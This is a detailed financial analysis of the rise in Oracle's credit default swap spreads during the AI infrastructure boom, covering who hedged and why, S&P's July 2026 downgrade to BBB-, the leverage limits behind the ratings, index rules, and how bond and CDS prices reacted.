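On 11 December 2025, three weeks after the imagined purchase, Oracle's spread reached 141 bp. A new buyer of the same protection would have paid about $178,000 upfront (0.41% × 4.3 × $10 million, using the unrounded annuity). The fund could have sold its protection for that sum, having bought it for $48,000. After about $6,000 in coupons, its profit would have been roughly $124,000, even though Oracle was still paying every creditor on time. Since 141 bp was the day's high, an actual seller would probably have made a little less.

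On a contract of this size, the buyer gains about $4,300 for each basis point the spread widens and loses about as much for each one it narrows. The buyer still pays the coupons if the spread doesn't move, so holding protection for years while waiting for a crash is expensive.

The fixed coupon makes it easier to take profits early. S&P Global describes an investor who, under the old system, bought protection at 141 bp and later sold it at 400 bp. The investor would collect the 259 bp difference each year, but a default would end both contracts and stop the income. With identical coupons, the two contracts cancel and the investor receives the profit in cash at once.

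### From under 50 to 198 basis points

| Date | Five-year CDS (bp) | Main influence |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 36 | Before the largest AI contracts |
| 19 November 2025 | 111, intraday high | Bond sales and new data-centre loans |
| 11 December 2025 | 141, intraday high | Higher spending forecast |
| Start of 2026 | about 144 | Expectation of heavy borrowing |
| 27 March 2026 | 198.18, record close | Borrowing across the technology industry |
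| 11 June 2026 | about 156 | Funding plan for fiscal 2027 |

The June 2025 figure comes from AllMind AI's *Oracle Credit Fear Gauge Hits Highest Since 2009 on AI Bubble Fears*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. The Japanese bank MUFG (2026) calculated that the price roughly quadrupled between September 2025 and mid-July 2026, which suggests it was still just under 50 bp in September.

*What the Bond Market Knows* (Spinel Capital, 2026) traces the start of the climb to September's $300 billion computing contract with OpenAI. Morgan Stanley's analysts added to it in October by telling clients to buy protection. They expected Oracle's net adjusted debt to grow from around $100 billion to roughly $290 billion by fiscal 2028. According to BondbloX's *Oracle's Bonds Tick Lower*, they also thought that "near-term credit deterioration and uncertainty" could lead other investors to hedge, which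 was a further reason to buy.

A series of bond sales by large technology companies pushed the price of Oracle's credit default swaps to 128 bp between 19 November and 11 December. On 11 December the price rose by as much as 17 bp, to 141 bp, after Oracle raised its spending forecast. Reportify's *Oracle’s Credit Risk Hits Highest Since 2009 on Earnings* attributes the jump to doubts about how soon that spending would produce a profit.

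The price of Oracle's credit default swaps fell 17% after the company published its funding plan in February, according to Rallies' *Oracle’s $45–50B Debt and Equity Plan Sends CDS 17% Lower*. A 17% drop from the level at the start of the year is about 25 bp, close to the 30 bp rally in Oracle's bonds. Spinel Capital notes that the relief lasted only weeks.

The United States and Iran were at war in March, and oil was above $100 a barrel, but the war explains little of the new record. Bloomberg's *US Credit Markets Rally After Trump Says War Could End Soon* (2026) put the cost of insuring a basket of investment-grade American companies at 55.03 bp on 9 March, after a fall of 3.42 bp that day. That index moved by a few basis points in all, while Oracle's spread rose by dozens. A small part of Oracle's rise may have come from traders switching around 20 March to a new five-year contract, which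 ends six months later than the old one, because longer protection usually costs more.

On 27 March the spread reached 198.58 bp during the day, above its previous peak from December 2008, according to GMT8 Press's summary of a Bloomberg report. It closed at 198.18 bp, according to 赵's article *AI风向标！甲骨文债券CDS升至历史新高* on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn. By 11 June it had dropped to about 156 bp. The funding plan announced the evening before helped, but it moved Oracle's longer bonds by only 12 to 15 bp, so most of the 42 bp decline probably came earlier in the spring, when Oracle sold no bonds.

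Oracle's CDS spread was probably between 165 and 185 bp on 8 July, the day before S&P's downgrade. The lower figure assumes that it only kept pace with Oracle's bond spreads, which had widened by about 10 bp since 11 June. The upper figure is a little below the level on 16 July, which was about 188 bp, based on the 10 bp rise that 赵 reports for the next day's record close. The news between 11 June and 8 July gives some reason to favour the upper half of the range. Oracle's June disclosures, including $260 billion of data-centre leases, "rattled investors", according to a Reuters analysis carried by Euronext. There were also reports that OpenAI might delay its stock-market listing until 2027, and Oracle's shares fell on 18 of the 22 trading days to early July.

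BondbloX's *Oracle’s 5Y CDS Spread Hits All Time Highs* put the price above 198 bp while S&P still rated Oracle BBB. That report almost certainly describes the March record, since no close exceeded it until 17 July. Small differences between records mean little because CDS trade privately between dealers and investors, and data providers estimate the price from the quotes they collect. For 17 July, for example, MUFG's chart of Bloomberg data shows 189 bp, while ICE Data Services recorded 198.23 bp.

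### Why traders chose Oracle

Investors hedging against an AI slump need a contract whose price will move if the slump comes. Microsoft, which S&P rates AAA, could write off a great deal of AI investment and still easily repay its lenders, so the price of credit default swaps on its debt might barely change. Swaps on Oracle's debt were more likely to react because Oracle had the lowest rating of the large hyperscalers and was already spending more cash than it earned.

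Oracle also gave traders a way to bet on OpenAI, a private company that publishes no financial statements. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted revenue, and the two companies are partners with the Japanese investment group SoftBank in Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure. Traders were still linking the two companies on 4 December 2026. Amid reports that OpenAI had missed its quarterly revenue goal by nearly 20%, the cost of protection against an Oracle default rose by 21.27 bp to a record 384.87 bp, according to BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide*.

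The contract was also easy to trade, which is unusual for a CDS. ISDA's *CDS Market Dynamics* (2026) counted 751 companies and governments with CDS trades in the last quarter of 2025. Only 20 of them averaged ten or more trades a day, and 14 of those were governments or other sovereign borrowers. Wealth Professional's *Investors love the AI upside and pay up to guard the downside* reported that demand for protection on highly rated American companies had been "thin to non-existent" earlier in 2025, because technology groups were paying for AI out of their own cash.

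Oracle was the fourth most traded US company in credit derivatives in September 2025, and by March 2026 it was first. Clarus' *Volumes and most active names in credit derivatives* (2026) counted 311 Oracle trades reported in the United States that month, or about 14 per working day, against 138 for American Airlines in second place. March is always a busy month, but the ranking does not depend on the season.

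When a swap has many buyers and sellers, dealers can quote buying and selling prices that are close together. A hedger then loses less when buying and selling the swaps, which attracts more hedgers. Matt Schrager of TD Securities told Bloomberg that "liquidity begets liquidity", in the article that Treasury & Risk republished. Some people therefore bought Oracle protection mainly because it was the easiest to buy. Lichtenberg and Roytburg recount that by October 2025 Lisa Shalett, chief investment officer of Morgan Stanley's wealth-management business, was checking Oracle's CDS price first thing every morning.

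In February 2026 JPMorgan began offering an alternative to hedging with Oracle CDS alone, a basket of CDS on Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Offers Clients a New CDS Basket to Hedge AI Debt Risk* (2026) reports that it trades in units of $25 million, with $5 million on each company. The basket spreads the hedge across the industry, but four-fifths of the protection covers companies with much stronger finances than Oracle's.

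### Who bought protection

Hedge funds were early buyers of the swaps. Some were betting against AI outright, while others owned technology shares or bonds and wanted a position that would gain in a sell-off.

Banks had a more specific reason to hedge. About 20 of them were lending $18 billion for a data-centre campus in New Mexico that Oracle would rent, on top of the $38 billion for sites in Texas and Wisconsin. The developers will repay these loans largely from Oracle's rent, so if Oracle's credit weakens, banks still holding the loans will find them harder to sell. AllMind AI's *Oracle’s Credit Risk Hits Highest Since 2009 on Earnings* lists these construction loans among the exposures that swap buyers were hedging in December.

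The hedge is imperfect. If a building is late or costs too much, the lender may lose money even if Oracle's spread doesn't change. A bank can also make money on its Oracle protection during an AI scare that doesn't hurt its loans.

Some bondholders bought protection too. In October, Morgan Stanley advised buying Oracle's five-year bonds together with five-year CDS, a trade that makes money when the bonds' spread exceeds the cost of insuring them.

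The seller of a credit default swap takes on much the same credit risk as a bondholder. At 198 bp, an investor confident that Oracle would not default before 2031 could earn almost 2% a year on the sum insured without buying a bond. But if the price of protection rises, the seller has a paper loss and the buyer a paper gain, even if Oracle never defaults.

### Trading volume and protection outstanding

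Reports on the size of this market mix up three quantities. Trading volume is the value of contracts traded during a period. The gross amount outstanding is the total value of contracts open on a given date. The net amount excludes positions that offset each other. If a dealer buys $10 million of protection from one fund and sells $10 million to another, the gross amount is $20 million but the net amount is $10 million, because the dealer's two positions cancel out.

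Trading in Oracle credit default swaps rose sharply in the autumn of 2025. Jigar Patel, a strategist at Barclays, counted about $5 billion of trades in the seven weeks to 14 November, up from a little over $200 million in the same weeks of 2024. A later count, reported by AllMind AI, reached $9.2 billion for the ten weeks to 5 December, against $410 million a year earlier. Both counts start in the last week of September, so about $4.2 billion traded in the final three weeks, or $1.4 billion a week, about twice the average for the first seven.

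The best source for amounts outstanding is the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation (DTCC), whose records cover about 98% of CDS trades worldwide. DTCC's *CDS Top 15 Report* (2025) does not list Oracle among the 15 companies with the most net protection outstanding at the end of August 2025, when the fifteenth company had $2.66 billion. Four months later DTCC ranked Oracle first, and its *CDS Top 15 Report* (2026) shows Oracle still first in late March, just ahead of Bank of America.

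| Oracle CDS | 26 December 2025 | 27 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Net amount outstanding | $4.92 billion | $6.01 billion |
| Gross amount outstanding | $15.6 billion | $23.0 billion |
| Contracts | 1,463 | 1,872 |
| Net change over a year | +334% | +466% |

The 466% rise implies that the net amount was about $1.1 billion in March 2025. During the first quarter of 2026, the gross amount grew by $7.5 billion and the net amount by $1.1 billion. Most of the new contracts therefore offset other positions, as expected when dealers stand between buyers and sellers and traders open and close positions.

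MUFG gives a much larger figure, $31 billion of "net notional outstanding" in the second quarter of 2026 for seven AI-related companies, including Oracle. But this figure is trading volume. According to the note under its chart, the bank multiplied average daily trading by the number of trading days in a quarter. DTCC's data also rule out the label, because none of the other six companies appeared in the March top 15, where the cutoff was $2.66 billion. Together with Oracle's $6 billion, the seven could have had at most about $22 billion outstanding then, and probably had far less.

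The $6 billion of net protection on Oracle's debt was about 5% of the $117 billion of its bonds in Bloomberg's index. After a default, there would be enough bonds to settle the contracts. Shortages were a problem for some companies before auctions became standard. But the CDS market was small compared with the bank loans. The New Mexico, Texas and Wisconsin financings came to $56 billion, so if banks had hedged a tenth of that with Oracle CDS, they would have needed almost as much net protection as existed in March.

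### Whether hedging inflated the price

With many buyers and little protection available, hedgers could have pushed the CDS price above what Oracle's own credit justified. Comparing the CDS price with the spread on an Oracle bond of the same maturity would test this. Investors hedging an AI loan or a portfolio of technology shares buy CDS, not Oracle bonds, so heavy hedging should lift the CDS price above the bond spread.

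For most of the period, Oracle's CDS did not trade far above its bond spreads. In the data that S&P Global published three weeks after the March record, the five-year CDS was never more than 18 bp above the bond spread. If the gap was 18 bp on the day of the record, bonds would still have implied a CDS price of about 180 bp. The autumn figures look similar. From September to mid-November, the CDS rose by about 60 bp, while Bank of America measured a 48 bp rise in Oracle's bond spreads.

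An excess of this kind should also be slow to disappear. To profit from an overpriced CDS, a trader has to sell protection and also borrow the bond and sell it, which is often harder than buying protection, according to S&P Global's primer. The opposite trade, buying both the bond and the CDS, is easier. If hedging had inflated the price of Oracle's CDS by 50 bp or more, the gap should have been visible.

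The test has a weakness because bond prices were distorted too. Fear that Oracle would issue more bonds widened its bond spreads in the winter, which can make an inflated CDS price look normal by comparison. The two markets also influence each other, since bond investors who see the price of protection jump may demand a higher spread, whatever caused the jump. S&P Global found that Oracle's CDS and bond spreads repeatedly diverged and then realigned, whereas Meta's CDS stayed at or below its bond spread. The evidence therefore counts against a large distortion in CDS alone, but it can't show that either market priced Oracle's default risk correctly.

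John Lloyd of Janus Henderson read the March record as a judgment on how much borrowing AI infrastructure would require, rather than a negative view of Oracle's fundamentals. The timing partly supports him because the record came amid heavy borrowing across the industry and more than two weeks after Oracle's quarterly results. But Oracle has to do so much of that borrowing itself that the two are hard to separate. In February, the price of protection fell 17% when Oracle announced that it would sell shares and limit its bond sales, although the AI industry's need for money had not changed.

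## Why S&P cut Oracle to BBB-, and what a fall to junk would take

S&P shared the hedgers' concern about how much money Oracle would need, and on 9 July 2026 it lowered the company's long-term rating from BBB to BBB-. Its stable outlook meant it did not expect to change the rating again within about two years. S&P also cut the short-term rating from A-2 to A-3, according to PPC Land. That rating applies to commercial paper, which companies sell to borrow for a few weeks or months. Few investors buy A-3 paper, but Oracle had only $1.5 billion of commercial paper outstanding at the end of May, so the long-term rating mattered far more.

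In its announcement, as quoted by Wisconsin Watch, S&P attributed Oracle's rising credit risk to the "rapidly expanding AI infrastructure business". Its analysts cited heavy capital spending, strong competition and "an uncertain path to profitability".

### Spending that outran S&P's forecasts

S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025, a year before the cut. Its forecasts at the time were far too low for capital expenditure and far too high for free cash flow, and it later had to raise its fiscal 2027 figure for capital expenditure and lower the one for free cash flow.

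| $ billion | S&P's earlier forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 | nearly 27 | 55.7 (actual) |
| Free cash flow, fiscal 2026 | about 1 | −23.7 (actual) |
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2027 | 60 | 90 to 95 (Oracle's guidance) |
| Free cash flow, fiscal 2027 | −24 | about −42 (S&P's July forecast) |

S&P admitted in July that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments" Oracle would have to make. It attributed most of the latest increase to more expensive components and new contracts. The distinction matters to lenders because new contracts bring in revenue along with their costs, while higher component prices bring in nothing extra unless Oracle can pass them on to customers.

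Ranganathan reports that Oracle expects customers to cover up to $25 billion of the bill in fiscal 2027, which reduces its own outlay to about $70 billion. S&P's $42 billion deficit figure already allows for these payments. The agency counted the prepayments and Oracle's plans to sell shares in the company's favour, and described Oracle's financial policy as more conservative than a year earlier.

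S&P also lowered the rating because Oracle's business is changing. It expects cloud infrastructure to grow from 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026 to almost 60% in fiscal 2028. Oracle's older software brings in steady support fees, so lenders could accept a lot of debt against it. Renting out computing power needs much more capital and has more competitors. SpaceX has begun leasing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thinks Meta could do something similar. S&P expects Oracle to fare worse in a downturn than the other hyperscalers, which have more money and more computing work of their own.

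### OpenAI and the long leases

S&P estimates that OpenAI accounts for half of the $638 billion in contracted revenue, or about $320 billion. CreditSights' *Oracle Client FAQs* (2026) describes the main contract as $300 billion over five years. That averages $60 billion a year, nearly as much as Oracle's fiscal 2026 revenue of $67.4 billion.

OpenAI will have to raise much of this money from investors. S&P thinks OpenAI can do so only if enthusiasm for AI lasts and its models stay among the best. The agency therefore tracks all of OpenAI's commitments to data-centre operators and chip makers to gauge its prospects. The Decoder's *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* mentions reports that SoftBank sought a $10 billion loan secured by OpenAI shares but had to settle for $6 billion because lenders found the private company hard to value.

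If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still owe rent on the data centres. It might be unable to leave them or have to find new tenants on worse terms. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would also suffer, but they could use some of the empty capacity themselves.

The leases are a risk even if OpenAI pays in full. They run for 15 to 19 years, whereas customers sign contracts of five years at most. Andrew Chang, S&P's analyst for Oracle, told Ranganathan that this mismatch was an "absolutely key risk". Oracle had $260 billion of leases that had not begun by the end of May. If they all ran for 17 years at level rent, and five-year customer contracts started on the first day, about $184 billion of the rent would fall due after those contracts ended. Oracle would have to renew the contracts or replace the customers two or three times before the leases ran out.

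Nobody can know what computing power will rent for in 2032. S&P considers current demand strong but warned that it could fall if AI developers can't raise money or stop selling their services below cost. Businesses might also spend less if AI doesn't pay off for them. Owning its data centres would give Oracle a way to raise cash in such a slump, but a company can't sell leased ones or borrow against them, as David Gonzales of Moody's pointed out.

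### The leverage tests

Rating agencies turn part of this judgment into a limit on leverage, which is debt divided by EBITDA. Chang put Oracle's leverage at 3.6 in May 2026 and expected it to peak at 4.4 during the next two fiscal years. S&P could downgrade Oracle again if it expected leverage to stay above 4.5.

Oracle's reported figures for May give a ratio of debt to EBITDA of 4.3, higher than S&P's 3.6, because S&P adjusts both debt and earnings. With borrowings of $129.5 billion, that ratio implies EBITDA of about $30 billion. S&P normally subtracts a company's spare cash from its debt, and subtracting all of Oracle's $31.9 billion in cash and securities would lower the ratio to 3.2. S&P then adds other obligations, such as leases already in use, which would help explain the rise to 3.6.

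PPC Land reports that S&P also added the $260 billion of future leases to debt, along with $13 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for electricity. The ratio of 3.6 can't include all of the leases. If it did, Oracle's debt would be about $390 billion, and it would need EBITDA of $108 billion to reach that ratio, more than three times what it earned. S&P probably adds the leases to the ratio as the data centres open and start to earn revenue.

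S&P cut the rating even though its leverage forecast had improved, because both the old and new forecasts were above 4, the limit for a BBB rating. It had expected leverage of 4.8 in fiscal 2027 before Oracle sold $5 billion of convertible preferred shares and planned to sell $20 billion of ordinary shares. The limit at BBB- is 4.5, which gives Oracle only slightly more room. If leverage peaks at 4.4, earnings just 2% or 3% below forecast would push it past that limit. A brief breach would not necessarily lead to another downgrade, since S&P's test is whether the higher level lasts.

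Oracle can also lower the ratio by selling shares. With EBITDA of $30 billion, each $3 billion raised from shareholders instead of lenders lowers it by 0.1. S&P believes Oracle is firmly committed to an investment-grade rating and would sell more shares after 2026 to protect it. David Brown, a portfolio manager at the bondholder Neuberger Berman, agrees. Shareholders bear the cost, as they did in November, when Oracle sold about 86 million shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the last closing price before the sale, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026).

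S&P said it could also downgrade Oracle if it came to believe that the company was not on course for positive free cash flow by fiscal 2029, or if it took a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole. A bad enough year for AI could therefore lead to a downgrade even if Oracle's own figures held up. An upgrade would require leverage of around 3.5 and consistently positive cash flow, which S&P thought unlikely within two years.

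### Why Moody's and Fitch stayed a notch higher

Moody's changed its outlook on Oracle to negative in July 2025, the same month as S&P, as *Moody's revises Oracle's outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025) reports. In February 2026, Moody's wrote that no other hyperscaler had entered the building phase with as much leverage or such negative cash flow. It expected leverage to rise and perhaps approach 5 for a time. That is higher than any figure in S&P's July forecast, partly because Moody's does not normally subtract cash from debt. Even so, Moody's rating was a notch above S&P's by mid-July.

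Fitch doesn't subtract cash from its main ratio either, but it leaves out leases and calculates a second ratio that includes rents. It said in February that it would consider negative action if the main ratio stayed above 3.5 or the second above 4. Those limits look stricter than S&P's 4.5, but they apply to a rating one notch higher.

By that standard, Oracle's reported ratio of 4.3 was already too high. In October 2025, Fitch expected its own measure of the ratio to approach 3.5 in fiscal 2026 and then fall, according to *Fitch affirms Oracle's BBB rating amid AI infrastructure investments* (2025). Four months later, Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in one day. Without that sale, the reported ratio in May would have been about 3.5. Fitch calculates earnings in its own way, so its figure for May may have been lower than 4.3, but its rating depended on leverage coming back down.

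Both agencies reviewed Oracle on 2 November 2026, when it announced the sale of $10 billion in shares and $10 billion in notes. Fitch affirmed Oracle's BBB rating with a stable outlook, according to *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网. Fitch thought Oracle's cash and securities of more than $37 billion, plus the new $20 billion, would cover its near-term spending. It expected free cash flow to turn clearly positive in fiscal 2029, with revenue above $180 billion and much lower capital expenditure. Revenue grew by 17% to $67.4 billion in fiscal 2026, and it has to grow by almost 40% a year for the next three years to reach that level.

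Moody's affirmed Oracle's Baa2 rating and kept its negative outlook. *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) reports Moody's estimate that Oracle's whole AI programme, including chips and leased buildings, could cost more than $500 billion. Adjusted leverage was above 4, and free cash flow over the year to August was −$35 billion. Unlike Oracle, Moody's subtracts dividends from free cash flow, which makes its figure almost $6 billion lower.

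Oracle told Moody's that the new money and its existing cash would last until the build-out could pay for itself in fiscal 2029. But when asked when free cash flow would turn positive, its chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, said, "We have not given a particular time frame on that yet" (Scott, 2026, *Credit Markets Brand Oracle And SpaceX As Junk*).

S&P still rated Oracle BBB- on 4 December, according to BriefTea. The three ratings were therefore unchanged since the July downgrade, although Oracle had by then borrowed another $10 billion it had not expected to borrow in 2026.

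### Koharki's case against investment grade

Kevin Koharki, an associate professor of accounting at Purdue University, thinks S&P should have cut Oracle to junk. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, compares S&P's forecasts for 2028 with Oracle's position in 2022. Revenue is 239% higher and debt 412% higher, while free cash flow is 32% lower and is negative in three of the years in between.

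Koharki also finds the forecasts inconsistent. They show interest costs rising by 271% over the same period, much less than debt. If both figures cover the same obligations, the average interest rate would have to fall by more than a quarter. That seems unlikely, because the bonds Oracle sold in February pay between 4.55% and 6.85%, while many of its older ones pay about 4%.

The gap may be partly a matter of timing, because a company that borrows heavily during a year pays only a few months' interest on some of the new debt. Leases can also add more to adjusted debt than to interest. Without S&P's full calculations, the gap is a reason to question the forecast but doesn't prove it wrong. Koharki's own summary also includes a figure that supports S&P, since cash flow before investment is forecast to grow by 400% to 450%, about as fast as debt.

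On a call with investors on 13 July, S&P's analysts conceded much of the criticism. They called Oracle and SpaceX "no doubt outliers for investment-grade" and accepted that Oracle's current ratios did not belong in that category. They kept Oracle at investment grade because they expect it to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five" of its contracts. They said they were giving the company time until then to prove its business case.

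Suppose Oracle spends $10 billion on chips in the first year of a contract, and the customer's payments leave it $3 billion a year after rent and running costs.

| End of year | Cash flow in the year ($bn) | Total so far ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | −7 |
| 2 | 3 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |

The contract makes money, but a company that signs a bigger one every year could report negative free cash flow for as long as it keeps growing. Oracle's current deficit therefore doesn't show whether its contracts are good or bad. Such deficits are also common in the industry. In August, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) forecast negative free cash flow across the six largest hyperscalers in both 2026 and 2027.

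The same example shows how much S&P's argument depends on customers staying to the end of their contracts. All of the profit comes in the last two years. If the customer fails after year three, Oracle has lost $1 billion and still has at least twelve years left on its lease. OpenAI accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted revenue.

Koharki's strongest argument is about the forecasts. S&P is asking lenders to overlook today's ratios because of what it expects in 2028 and 2029, but its forecast of Oracle's capital expenditure for fiscal 2026 was off by half. Its analysts said on the call that they were routinely "playing catch up" with Oracle's spending, and they called the company a "show me" story with limited visibility. Forecasts this uncertain can support a rating, but they are weak grounds for a stable outlook.

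### What would take Oracle out of the investment-grade indexes

Most index funds would treat Oracle as junk only if at least two of the three agencies rated it junk, because Bloomberg's main US indexes use the middle rating. From July's ratings, the smallest cuts that would do this are one notch by S&P and two by either Moody's or Fitch.

The other large family of bond indexes, from the exchange company ICE, uses an average. It gives each grade a number, such as 9 for BBB, 10 for BBB- and 11 for BB+, then averages the three agencies' numbers and rounds to the nearest grade. The two methods can rate the same company differently.

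| Further cuts after July | S&P | Moody's | Fitch | Middle rating | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | BBB- | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | BBB |
| S&P by one | BB+ | Baa2 | BBB | BBB | BBB- |
| S&P by one, Moody's by one | BB+ | Baa3 | BBB | BBB- | BBB- |
| S&P by one, Moody's by two | BB+ | Ba1 | BBB | BB+ (junk) | BBB- |
| S&P by one, Moody's by two, Fitch by one | BB+ | Ba1 | BBB- | BB+ (junk) | BB+ (junk) |

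Three notches of cuts would remove Oracle's bonds from Bloomberg's investment-grade index, and a fourth would remove them from ICE's as well. Some investors have stricter rules that go by the lowest rating, and under those rules one more cut by S&P would make the bonds junk.

Agencies usually lower a large company's rating one notch at a time, so Moody's would probably lower Oracle to Baa3 before any cut to junk. In a podcast on 31 July, Lindsay Tyler of Morgan Stanley saw a risk that Oracle would have two ratings at the lowest investment-grade level, "maybe even by calendar year-end". A further one-notch cut by both of those agencies would then remove Oracle from Bloomberg's index.

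Tyler nevertheless called a fall to junk a medium-term risk, "not immediate". The risk depended on whether Oracle could finish the data centres and make money from them. The November reviews were consistent with that timing, as Moody's and Fitch both left Oracle two notches above junk and only Moody's had a negative outlook.

### Forced sellers and a shortage of buyers

If Bloomberg's index dropped Oracle, funds that track the index would have to sell at about the same time, because Bloomberg updates the index at the end of each month. Other investors would have more choice. Some mandates give managers several months to sell a bond that has fallen to junk, or let them keep it. Insurers can generally hold junk bonds but need more capital to back them, so they have a reason to sell even when no rule requires it.

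The $117 billion of Oracle bonds in the index would therefore not all come up for sale at once. But even a quarter of them would be about $29 billion, more than Oracle's record bond sale in February. Oracle attracted buyers for that sale by promising not to issue more bonds that year, but forced sellers would have to lower their prices to attract them.

If Oracle fell to junk, the natural buyers of its bonds would be junk-bond funds. In a television discussion posted on Dailymotion, a presenter cited an estimate by the journalist James Crombie that Oracle would make up about 10% of the junk-bond market. Oracle has $117 billion of bonds, so a 10% share implies a market of about $1.2 trillion including Oracle. If the market were worth $1.5 trillion without Oracle, the share would be nearer 7%.

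Either share is far above the limits many funds set for a single company, which the presenter put at about 2% in some cases. Bloomberg and ICE publish versions of their junk indexes that cap each company at 2%. If every investor in a $1.2 trillion market bought Oracle up to that cap, they would hold about $23 billion, a fifth of its index debt. Existing owners would need to keep the rest, or hedge funds and other investors without such caps would need to buy it. The price would have to fall far enough to persuade them.

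Bond prices fall when investors expect sales of this kind, as they did in the winter when investors expected new issues. Part of the price drop from a downgrade to junk can therefore come while the rating is still BBB-.

### Loans, leases and power contracts tied to the rating

A downgrade doesn't change the payments on a fixed-rate bond unless the bond has a clause that links its coupon to the rating. Oracle's bond due in 2045, for example, will pay 4.125% a year whatever its rating. Without such a clause, a downgrade raises Oracle's interest costs only when it replaces old debt or adds new debt. Fitch expects Oracle to refinance about $10 billion that matures in fiscal 2028. An extra percentage point on that sum would cost $100 million a year, which is little compared with the $1.4 billion of interest that Scott reports for the three months to August alone.

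Some of its other financing does depend on the rating. Ranganathan identifies a $10 billion revolving credit line, which Oracle can draw on and repay as needed, and whose interest rate is linked to the rating. If Oracle had borrowed the full amount, each extra quarter of a percentage point would cost $25 million a year. The terms of the $14 billion debt for the Michigan data centre are also linked to Oracle's rating, but the borrower is RD Michigan Property Owner, so Oracle's share of any extra cost would depend on its lease.

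Oracle gave investors a broader warning shortly before the July downgrade. It said rating changes could raise the interest on existing or future debt, make short-term borrowing harder or more expensive, and affect the terms of long-term commitments such as data-centre leases. Lenders to the data centres' developers also depend on Oracle's rent. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the investment firm Blue Owl Capital had withdrawn from funding a $10 billion Oracle data centre because of concerns about Oracle's debts and spending. Blue Owl denied that debt was the reason.

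Electricity suppliers can ask for security too. Oracle is helping develop a data-centre campus in Port Washington, Wisconsin, where the utility We Energies may have to build new power plants to supply it. The state's regulator wants large data-centre operators to post collateral unless they have a very high credit rating, so that other customers don't have to pay for a plant if an operator goes bankrupt. Wisconsin Watch gives the threshold as AAA-, which isn't a grade on S&P's scale, and estimates that the rule could cost Oracle at least $100 million a year.

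The July downgrade did not trigger that requirement, because Oracle was already well below the threshold at BBB, but it made the rule harder to challenge. Oracle had sued the regulator in June, and We Energies had argued that Oracle would have to lose tens of billions of dollars in value before its creditors lost anything. In the week of the downgrade, the regulator refused to reconsider. The Citizens Utility Board, a consumer group, backed the regulator, arguing that an investment-grade rating "provides little advance warning of financial difficulties".

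The larger cost of a junk rating would come from the debt Oracle has yet to sell. In January CreditSights estimated that Oracle would need to issue about $70 billion of debt by the end of fiscal 2028. Oracle sold $25 billion of bonds in February and $10 billion in November, which leaves about $35 billion, and it has raised its spending plans since the estimate. With a junk rating, it would have to sell the remaining bonds to funds that might already hold as much Oracle debt as their rules allow.

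## How prices reacted in July, and how much they had anticipated

Oracle's bonds lost a little value when S&P announced the downgrade on Thursday 9 July, and its shares rose. The larger falls came over the next two weeks, when a new Chinese AI model added to doubts about the returns on AI spending. The cost of insuring Oracle's debt for five years reached about 215 basis points (bp) in late July, but most of the rise from its 2025 level had happened before the downgrade.

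### The day of the downgrade

S&P published its decision during US trading hours, so that day's closing prices include the first reaction. The spread on Oracle's bond due in 2036 widened from 175 bp on 8 July to 184 bp on 9 July, according to 东方财富网's *甲骨文惨遭标普降级 信用评级距“垃圾级”仅一步之遥！* (2026). This was almost certainly the 5.7% bond that Oracle sold in February at a spread of 145 bp. BondbloX reported that the older 4.125% bond due in 2045 fell 0.7 points to 67.9 cents on the dollar. At that price, a 0.7-point fall adds about 9 bp to the yield, which is about the same as the widening in the 2036 bond's spread.

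Oracle's bonds had reacted more strongly to other news. The spread on the notes due in 2035 widened by 17 basis points (bp) on 12 December, amid reports of data-centre delays. A 9 bp move cost owners of the 2036 bond about 65 cents per $100 of face value.

The broader market explains little of the move. The investment firm Payden & Rygel (2026) put the average spread on investment-grade corporate bonds at 75 bp, up 1 bp over the week.

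Amazon's sale of $25 billion of bonds that week may have contributed. Amazon had to offer over 10 bp more than its existing bonds paid, and orders came to only about twice the amount for sale, according to IR+M's *Weekly Fixed Income Market Update* (2026). In February Oracle had attracted orders for five times the $25 billion of bonds it was selling, without paying such a premium. If investors want a higher yield to lend to Amazon, they will want one from Oracle too. But Amazon had already priced its bonds when IR+M wrote on 9 July, so Oracle's spread the day before probably included much of the effect.

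The reaction in credit default swaps (CDS) has to be estimated. Five-year protection probably cost between 165 and 185 bp on 8 July and about 188 bp on 16 July, a rise of 3 to 23 bp over six trading days. The downgrade was only one of the events in that period. A 9 bp rise on 9 July, matching the bonds, would be consistent with these estimates.

Oracle's shares dipped when the news came out, then recovered and closed 2.65% higher, which Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) rounds to 2.7%. 东方财富网 suggests that shareholders cared more about Oracle's $638 billion of contracts than about its debts. A simpler explanation is that the shares had fallen on most days since early June and were already recovering that day when S&P announced the downgrade. The downgrade also revealed little about the business that Oracle had not disclosed in June.

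### From 10 to 31 July

| Date | Bond spreads (bp) | Five-year CDS (bp) | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 July | 2036 bond: 175 | 165 to 185 (estimate) | – |
| 9 July | 2036 bond: 184 | – | Up 2.65% |
| 16 July | – | About 188 | Down nearly 6% |
| 17 July | 2036 bond: about 196; 2056 bond: about 255 | 198.23, record close | Closed at about $126 |
| 20 July | 2036 bond: 205; 2056 bond: 263 | 203, intraday high | Down as much as 4% |
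| By 27 July | – | 212 to 215 | – |

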